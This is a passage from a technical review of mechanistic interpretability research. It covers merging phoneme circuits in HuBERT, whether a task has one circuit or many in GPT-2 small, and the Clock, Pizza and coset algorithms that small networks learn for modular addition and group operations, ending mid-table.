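These unions held up much better than those of the string operations, probably in part because the circuits share few weights. The two pronoun circuits shared 0.91% of their combined weights, compared with about 0.7% expected for two random sets of that size. When two circuits use almost separate weights, a union mostly places them side by side. The joined circuit performs the two original tasks but no new one. All six tasks also require choosing which of two words fits, so the circuits are unlikely to push the network in opposite directions.

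Mondorf and colleagues took all their circuit unions from a trained network with 58 million parameters. Yu and colleagues mistakenly say that they used only models generated with Tracr, and so describe their own result as the first successful composition of circuits outside toy settings. Mondorf and colleagues used Tracr to check their mask method on four compiled programs, where they knew which neurons belonged to the circuit. The method recovered all of those neurons, even for a faulty echo program that was right only 42% of the time.

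### Thirty-nine circuits for speech

The largest attempt so far, *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), studies HuBERT, a transformer that turns speech recordings into vectors that other programs can use. The paper uses DiscoGP and recordings of 20 English speakers saying 10,329 short syllables, each a consonant followed by a vowel or the reverse, to find 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit makes a yes-or-no classification, such as whether the syllable contains a particular vowel.

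A Periodic Table of Learned Circuits tells vowels apart by comparing the outputs of 15 vowel circuits. Each circuit has its own threshold, and the method picks the vowel whose circuit exceeds its threshold by the most. With the circuits run separately, it named the right vowel 82.3% of the time. The question was how much the circuits could share before accuracy fell.

A plain union did much worse than separate circuits across the vowel pairs. Wei and colleagues give two reasons. The first is density domination. Some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so a union consists mostly of the larger circuit and behaves like it. The remedy is to scale the masks. For each matrix in the network, the rule compares a circuit's density d, the fraction of entries it keeps, with the geometric mean t of all the circuits' densities:

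scale = t / d, limited to between 0.05 and 5

Suppose one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and another keeps 18%. The geometric mean is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06, or 6%, so the rule multiplies the sparse mask by 6/2 = 3 and the dense mask by 6/18 ≈ 0.33. Each circuit then counts as if it kept 6 of every 100 weights. The upper limit applies to a pair only if one circuit is more than 25 times as dense as the other. The rule assumes that a circuit's influence depends on how many weights it keeps, which could be wrong for a circuit with a few very large weights.

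The other problem is interference, in which a weight that one circuit needs harms another, and scaling doesn't solve it. Suppose circuit A keeps a weight of 2 from one input to a neuron, and circuit B keeps a weight of −2 from a different input to the same neuron. When both inputs are 1, the neuron outputs 2 in circuit A but 2 − 2 = 0 in the union, so circuit A loses its signal.

Wei and colleagues deal with interference by trial and error. Their program goes through the network's matrices from input to output and tries using the union of the circuits' masks for each one. It keeps the change only if every circuit's F1 score, which balances missed phonemes against false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its score when run alone. Pairs of vowel circuits joined this way did about as well as separate ones. The procedure doesn't predict which matrices two circuits can share.

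### Merging in a tree

The number of tests needed to join 15 vowels depends on the order in which they are joined. Adding one vowel at a time is slow because each step tests every vowel in the growing group again. With 16 circuits, this takes 2 + 3 + ... + 16 = 135 tests for each matrix. Joining the circuits in pairs, then the pairs in fours, and so on takes four rounds of 16 tests, or 64.

The order affected accuracy as well as speed. Adding one vowel at a time gave 77.9%, against 81.8% for the balanced order. A third method, which always joined the two most compatible groups, reached 82.2%, close to the 82.3% that the separate circuits reached. But it was sometimes the slowest, so Wei and colleagues preferred the balanced order.

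They also had to preserve earlier merges when a later one failed. Suppose vowels 1 and 2 can share a certain matrix, and so can vowels 3 and 4, but all four together can't. If a program tried to merge all four, failed, and returned each vowel to its private mask, it would lose both pairings. CircuitTree avoids this by storing the merges as a tree. The original circuits are the leaves, and each branching point records which matrices the circuits below it can share. To find vowel 1's mask for a matrix, the program starts at the top and moves down until it reaches a level where the matrix is shared. In the example, it would find the mask that vowels 1 and 2 share. If vowel 1 shares the matrix with no other circuit, the program uses vowel 1's private mask.

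### How a phoneme circuit becomes a syllable

Wei and colleagues built one tree for the vowels and one for the consonants, and used them together to transcribe whole syllables. The transcriptions were correct 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits ran separately. Some circuits shared 99.5% of the matrices, and all of them shared 30.3%.

The researchers present the transcriber as a new ability because no phoneme circuit can name a syllable, but much of that ability comes from the design around the circuits. A separate gate circuit, also found with DiscoGP, determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The vowel tree then names the vowel, the consonant tree names the consonant, and a fixed template puts them in the order set by the gate. No phoneme circuit uses another's output. The researchers supplied the knowledge that a syllable has one consonant and one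 vowel.

Multiplying vowel accuracy by consonant accuracy predicts about the same result. The separate vowel circuits were right 82.3% of the time. In an earlier study of HuBERT by the same researchers, a single circuit that chose among all 24 consonants was right 79.4% of the time. If vowel and consonant errors are independent and the gate makes few mistakes, about 0.823 × 0.794 = 65% of whole syllables should be right, close to the 66.0% for separate circuits. The match is only rough because the consonant figure comes from a different kind of circuit, but it suggests that any interaction between the circuits has little effect on accuracy.

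The circuits also share less than the 99.5% figure implies, because it counts whole matrices, not individual weights. After a successful merge, two circuits count as sharing a matrix because both now use the union of their masks, even if their original masks had no weight in common. The figure therefore measures how much merging the circuits could tolerate, and is only weak evidence of whether HuBERT had used the same parts for different phonemes. About 70% of the matrices still had more than one version, so different phonemes still used partly different circuits. Merging the vowels also barely reduced the reported density, from 1.13% to 1.10%.

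Wei and colleagues repeat the mistaken claim that Mondorf's study was limited to Tracr models. They also mistakenly compare their results with an accuracy of 86.4% on vowels for the full HuBERT model. In the earlier study, that is the accuracy on the training data, and the accuracy on new recordings is 79.8%. The other figures are for new recordings, so the separate circuits and the balanced tree both did slightly better than the full model with a simple output layer, not worse.

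The earlier study, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), includes a test that helps explain how a circuit can outperform the network it came from. The researchers ran DiscoGP on a network with HuBERT's design but random weights and a random output layer. The search could only choose which weights and connections to keep, not change any weight. The resulting circuits picked the right one of 15 vowels 77.3% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing and 89.2% for circuits from the trained HuBERT. For consonants, circuits from the random network scored 57.4% and those from the trained network 79.4%.

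Wei and colleagues stress the gap, which shows that HuBERT's training left something useful for the search to find. They also acknowledge that learning a mask gives the network some capacity to adapt, much as fine-tuning does. Because the search can keep or remove each weight, it can build a fairly good vowel recogniser even from random weights. So a phoneme circuit is partly something HuBERT learned and partly something the search constructed, and we can't tell from the joined system's accuracy how much comes from each. Repeating the whole CircuitTree procedure on circuits from a random network would help, because if those merged just as well, the success of merging would reflect the flexibility of masks more than any modularity in HuBERT.

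## Does a network have only one circuit for each task?

A search flexible enough to find a vowel recogniser in random weights might also find several good circuits for one task in the same trained network. That would be a problem for a catalogue, because a list of connections can't identify the circuit for a task if another search would return a different list.

Most discovery methods return one circuit per task, and researchers usually describe it as the circuit for that task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that each task has only one circuit the functional anisotropy hypothesis. They point out that the usual ways of scoring discovery methods also depend on this assumption. Some benchmarks check whether a method recovers the circuit that Tracr compiled into a model, and others reward the smallest circuit that still does the task.

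### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They used DiscoGP, but masked only the connections (edges) between heads and MLP layers, not the individual weights. Each edge e has a trainable number l_e, and a function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1 that acts roughly as the chance of keeping the edge. Training lowers this sum:

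loss = task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap

overlap = (sum of σ(l_e) over edges in earlier circuits) / (number of edges in the network)

The first three terms are DiscoGP's usual objective. The overlap term adds a penalty for each edge from an earlier circuit, so the search reuses an edge only if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

On sentences with two names (the IOI task), the penalised search gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, or 3.56% and 3.97% of the network's roughly 32,500. Each chose the right name in 100% of test sentences with everything else set to zero. They had 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1%. If the second circuit's edges were a random selection, it would contain 3.97% of the first circuit's edges:

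1,158 × 0.0397 ≈ 46 shared edges, an overlap of about 1.9%

The two circuits share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, but over 90% of each circuit's edges are not in the other. On seven grammar benchmarks and a task about Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1–11.0%, and every circuit had at least 91.3% accuracy.

Without the penalty, two IOI searches with different random seeds found circuits whose edges overlapped by 18.5%. The search therefore tends to select certain edges, and the penalty steers it away from them. The two IOI circuits found with the penalty overlapped much more in nodes than in edges, sharing 64.2% of the heads, MLP layers and other nodes that either one used. But each circuit used around 70% of all nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

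### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 IOI circuits, averaging 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

A less drastic interpretation is possible. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones did. Requiring every circuit to include an edge before counting it as part of the core is also very strict. An edge with a 95% chance of appearing in each circuit would appear in all 20 only 36% of the time.

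Other discovery methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC's circuit depended on the order in which it tested the heads in a layer, and edge attribution patching gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, gave more similar circuits when they had to match GPT-2 small's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of IOI circuits then overlapped by 34%, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Much of the variety may therefore come from requiring circuits to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

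The 11 common edges formed a circuit with over 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among them found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head L10H7, and then to the output.

L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. In this circuit nothing feeds its queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every token. The prompt "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" has 14 tokens. If full attention to a name lowered its logit by 14, "Brian" would lose 2 because it occurs twice, and "Justin" would lose 1. The circuit would pick "Justin" by suppressing the more frequent name more strongly, without any of the inhibition heads or name movers that Wang and colleagues described. They found that L10H7 works against the right answer in the intact network.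 The three-edge circuit therefore seems to solve the task in a way that GPT-2 small normally doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it. The damage from removing a second edge must involve other routes through the network.

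The three edges together were harder to replace. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, their search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found good circuits once they split the prompts by the order of the names, but the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

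### Why many circuits might exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on superposition. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits, so finding a circuit is like choosing numbers with a given total. From 1 to 6, one can make 7 as 1 + 6, 2 + 5 or 3 + 4, and these pairs have no number in common. A network with thousands of edges offers far more combinations.

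The proof divides the possible outputs into small cells and counts the circuits of a given size. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same logits. If a cell contains enough circuits, at least two of them must have little overlap. Small differences in the logits don't change the answer as long as the right name's logit leads by more than twice the difference.

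The proof has several gaps when applied to real models. The effects of edges don't add up when the edges work like AND gates, as in induction, and removing 96% of a network is a large change. The counting step shows that two circuits agree with each other, but only assumes that they agree with the full network. The number of cells also multiplies with every prompt. The proof counts each head and MLP layer as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even with only two distinguishable outputs per prompt, 156 prompts would give as many cells as circuits, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Using finer edges raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The case for many circuits therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

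### Backups or parallel mechanisms?

Researchers already knew that networks contain backup components. Wang and colleagues' backup name movers do little until the main name movers are ablated, and then they restore most of the lost performance. In 2023, other researchers described the hydra effect, a more general version in which a later component compensates when an important head or layer is removed. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because all of them are active in normal operation, not only after a component is removed.

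The paper's own completeness test casts doubt on whether the two IOI circuits are independent. With the first circuit removed, the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but its accuracy was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. If the circuits were independent, either one should be enough to do the task. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is disabled. The search also rewards a circuit if the rest of the network fails without it, so the test is not neutral.

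### Can an explanation be unique?

A similar question arises in statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

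Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly. When they assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit, an average of 535.8 assignments fitted. XOR can be described as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and tests of this kind may accept both descriptions for the same network. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network implemented them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

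The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced this number, up to about four functions. Language models have far more parts but also perform far more tasks, so these results don't predict how many interpretations they would allow. Wrong interpretations are also especially likely to pass when the task is XOR, because there are only four input combinations to test them on.

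Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more for a periodic table, because its users need to know whether two researchers have found the same entry.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this question in pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it was on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

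Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead and four of the 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The number of "circuits" can therefore depend on the size of the lead, even if the mechanism stays the same.

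### One task, several mechanisms

A model may need different circuits for sentences that researchers group under one task name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants of a task require the same kind of answer but differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, counting a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded measurement noise.

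In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven pairs neither did. One-way transfer can occur when one variant needs everything the other does and something more. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two didn't work for three. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. They came from IOI and entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.

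Averaging over a mixed set of prompts can hide such differences. The researchers searched for a single circuit on a mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this combined circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, although a circuit for either task alone did badly on the other. Of the combined circuit's edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

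They propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before searching for circuits. This separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, though the resulting circuits were sharply divided in only four. In the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

### What a network could do and what it does

A subgraph that works alone, with everything else set to zero, shows that the network's weights contain a solution, but not that the network uses it. A search can find such a subgraph even in random weights, which contain no knowledge of the task. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks over random weights that they never changed. With a pretrained layer for representing words, the resulting subnetworks reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on a translation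 benchmark.

For this reason, *Break It Down* (2023) includes a random-network control like the one Wei and colleagues later ran for speech. Chen and colleagues' circuits need the same control, although GPT-2 small's learned weights would probably still give better circuits than random weights would.

Replacing signals with zeros can also make parts of a network look more specific than they are. Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The values were nearly constant across the questions, so the zeros had removed a steady signal that the model depended on, not information about a particular city.

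### Different edges, same algorithm

Another reply is that edges are the wrong thing to compare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task. The prompts differed only in how common their words were. Circuits for common and rare words overlapped by as little as 0.37, which might suggest separate mechanisms.

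Functional tests suggested the opposite. Edges that appeared at only one level of word frequency had zero accuracy alone. When these edges were added to those common to all conditions, they helped with other frequencies 81–97% as much as with their own. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. This shared core included the familiar connection from previous-token heads to induction heads.

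The core was much weaker when it included only the edges common to all five conditions, which recovered only about 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. Chen and colleagues' 11 common edges may likewise understate the structure their 20 circuits share, and counting the edges that appear in most of those circuits would be a fairer test.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models where ablation confirmed that the two routes used different components, circuits for the same route overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different routes by 0.21. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the copying circuits share one mechanism, but the method had no penalty pushing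 the circuits apart. Chen and colleagues' circuits overlap far less and could still work differently.

Li and Subramani found whole components too general and single neurons too variable, so switching from edges to larger or smaller units doesn't settle whether a network has only one circuit for each task.

### Experiments that could decide

Removing several circuits from the intact network would test whether it runs them in parallel. Of the edges in the two IOI circuits, 1,062 appear only in the first and 1,193 only in the second. A researcher could replace the signals on one set, then the other, then both, with signals from prompts that use different names rather than with zeros. If the network normally uses both circuits, it should still answer correctly when either set is replaced, but not when both are.

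Swapping an internal value in each circuit would test whether the two circuits run the same algorithm. GPT-2 small records where the repeated name first occurred and uses this position to avoid answering with that name. If changing the recorded position changes the answer in both circuits as it does in the full network, they are probably different implementations of one algorithm. If it changes the answer in only one circuit, they should have separate entries.

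New prompts could expose circuits that use shortcuts. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" when "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice. If the three-edge circuit works by suppressing the more frequent name, it should choose "John" on these prompts.

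## Do separately trained small networks learn the same algorithm?

If one trained network can contain several circuits for the same task, two separately trained networks might differ even more. Researchers can check this best on tasks small enough to work out nearly everything a network does. The usual choice is modular addition, which wraps round after a fixed number, as a clock does after 12, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Language models also do addition modulo 10 when they find the last digit of a sum. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c.

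### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised those pairs and only much later learned to add pairs it had not seen. The researchers then worked out how it added them.

The network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, a method now known as the Clock algorithm. Modulo 12, one step round the circle is w = 30 degrees, and 9 + 5 works like this:

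1. Each number becomes an angle: 9 × 30° = 270° and 5 × 30° = 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each.
2. The network adds the angles, which gives 420°, the same direction as 60°. Since it has only cosines and sines, it has to multiply them: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb). Here that is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°. A similar formula gives the sine.
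3. Each possible answer gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For c = 2 this is cos(360°) = 1, the highest possible value. The answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

On a larger circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998 modulo 113. The network therefore used five circles with different step sizes, or frequencies, and added up the scores. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

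Nanda and colleagues found that five cosine waves, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with these waves reduced the loss on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies from the network lowered its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Averaging points

The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention because attention weights multiply the information a head copies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 with every attention weight fixed at the same value. These networks could only add the two points, yet they still learned the task perfectly, using a method the researchers called the Pizza algorithm.

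The algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. In the 12-hour example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint is in the direction of 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. The pair 11 and 3 has the same sum, 2, and its midpoint is in the direction of 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle turns both 210° and 30° into 60°, which is the angle for 2.

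The MLP layer does the doubling. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that each neuron acts like one rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles add up to approximately an integral equal to the cosine the network needs. In the network the paper studied most closely, the approximation was off by only 3–5%.

The resulting scores have an extra factor:

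Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 and 5, the factor is |cos(60°)| = 0.5, so every score is half its Clock value:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Pizza score | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The right answer still scores highest, but its lead is half as large. Numbers that differ by 6, such as 9 and 3, sit on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre and the factor is cos(90°) = 0, so every answer scores zero. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although their sum is 2 and the sum of 9 and 3 is 0. A second circle with steps of 60° separates these pairs, because it places both 9 and 3 at 180° and both 10 and 4 at 240°.

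Zhong and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a trained network. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three. It got every sum right when it also used its other three circles, which had doubled steps. A Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

### Which networks become clocks?

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between these two designs, blending ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions, and classified each network with two tests. The first measured whether small changes to the two inputs had the same effect on the scores, as they should if the network simply adds the inputs. The similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network. The second measured how much the right answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers, a dependence predicted by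 the extra factor in the Pizza formula.

As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a larger share. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention, so wide networks rely more on adding. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

Many networks fit neither description. Zhong and colleagues analysed only networks that arranged their numbers almost perfectly in circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

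Even the difference between Clock and Pizza depends on where one measures. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Yip and colleagues measured the complete output of a network with fixed attention and found the reverse, 86% for Pizza and 98% for Clock. Most neurons in their network also carried a weak signal at twice their main frequency. This signal favours the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, which is when the Pizza score is weakest. The main signals follow the Pizza formula, but adding the weak ones produces scores close to Clock's.

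### From clocks to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of things that can be combined in pairs and undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups to see whether one algorithm would explain them all.

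They proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. In addition modulo 12, the matrix for 5 rotates the plane by 150°, and multiplying it by the matrix for 9 gives a rotation of 420°, which is the same as 60°, the rotation for 2. The network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. The Clock algorithm is a special case. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic representations, and each can serve as a separate circuit.

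Chughtai and colleagues used this result to test weak and strong universality. Weak universality, which is close to the usual version, holds that models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, which is stricter than the usual claim that representations converge on a shared form.

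Their results supported the weak version but not the strong one. The algorithm described the networks for all seven groups, in two designs, with four random seeds each. But when they trained 50 networks on reorderings of five objects, changing only the seed, the networks used different representations. The most common were the sign, a single number that shows whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and one with 4-by-4 matrices. Two with 5-by-5 matrices appeared less often, and one with 6-by-6 matrices never did. The number of representations per network also varied, though two was the most common.

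Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a "periodic table" of universal features might still exist for real tasks, even if strong universality fails. Their own case comes unusually close to having one, because mathematics provides the complete list of possible entries in advance, though not which ones a network will learn. They had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but found only a rough tendency. Networks also learned one of the two representations with 4-by-4 matrices more often than the other, even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights.

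### Two explanations for the same networks

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects, with the same network design, and reached a different conclusion. It found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the one-number sign representation. The neurons tracked cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the object in one given place to another given place.

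For example, a pair of ReLU neurons can test whether two reorderings, applied one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the object to some intermediate place, which adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the first neuron's input for places 1 to 5. The second reordering moves the object in some place to place 1, and that place adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two contributions cancel only when the places match. If both are place 2, for instance, the contributions are −2 and 2. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative, so the second neuron repeats the test with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the object has not gone to place 1. With five starting places and five final places, 25 such tests are enough to identify the combined reordering.

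Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects. In 126 of them, accuracy did not change when the researchers removed the neurons that failed their test for tracking cosets. Under their account, the useful signal is whether two inputs cancel, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help because negative totals would no longer be lost. The matrix account did not predict this. The replacement cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

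Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both the coset explanation and the representation explanation, because a neuron that tracks cosets also produces patterns that line up with particular representations. Ablating the important parts doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because mostly the same parts matter in both.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly combined the two earlier explanations. They found that the representation matrices do play a role, and that they do so by rearranging a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For reorderings of four objects, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. They also proposed a demanding test of any explanation, which is that it should let us prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. For reorderings of five objects,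 their explanation gave such a proof three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation might be wrong or incomplete, or the method of proof might be too loose.

### A single algorithm for Clock and Pizza?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that we can recover a number from its remainders after several smaller divisions. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can add 9 and 5 modulo 12 by working with remainders:

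- Dividing by 3, the remainders of 9 and 5 are 0 and 2. The answer must have remainder 2, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11.
- Dividing by 4, both remainders are 1. The answer must have remainder 2, so it is 2, 6 or 10.
- Only 2 is on both lists.

The two lists are cosets in this group. Because 59 is prime, addition modulo 59 has no smaller divisions to use, but networks still learn it. McCracken and colleagues propose that each circle gives an approximate list, consisting of the numbers near the right answer on that circle. On the ordinary 12-hour circle, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3, so the list is 1, 2 and 3. On a circle with steps of 150°, the order is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, so the list is 9, 2 and 7. The network picks 2 because it is on both lists. In this account, it matters little whether a network gets its lists by the Clock or the Pizza method.

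They also calculated how many circles a network needs. If it picks its frequencies at random and adds up one cosine score for each, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth, five frequencies are enough modulo 59 and nine are enough modulo 10,000. The number therefore grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, like the number of remainders in the exact theorem.

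The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and a range of moduli and training settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with these fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in a large share of the networks. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus, as the formula predicts. For modulus 66, some frequencies give exact cosets, and networks learned those frequencies more often than others.

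Some results fit less well. Many neurons in the deeper layers of transformers had to be described with a more complicated wave that depends on the sum of a and b. Networks with one hidden layer that receive the numbers directly, instead of learning a vector for each number, use all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues showed that adding a layer or learned vectors reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why.

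*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, compares the shapes formed by the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In Pizza networks, these inputs form a filled disc, as they should if the network adds two points on a circle. Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, formed almost the same disc. Across hundreds of networks of each design, the two kinds were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. Zhong and colleagues had instead compared the networks' outputs and gradients, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, because networks can form the same disc and still differ in how they turn it into scores.

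Networks that received a and b side by side, without adding them, were clearly different. Their first layer formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the disc is a flattened torus and conclude that universality still holds if we allow for such flattening.

Recent work agrees mostly on the general features of what these networks learn. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies that found it. Barez and colleagues summarise the learned algorithm as using trigonometric identities to carry out modular addition, a description that covers both Clock and Pizza.

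### The answer depends on the level of description

Whether two networks have learned the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. For modular addition, the levels look like this:

| What the networks must share | Do they match? |
|---|---|
| The same frequencies | Usually not. In 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained with different seeds, the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values |
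| The same number of frequencies | Roughly. Most of those networks had three to five |
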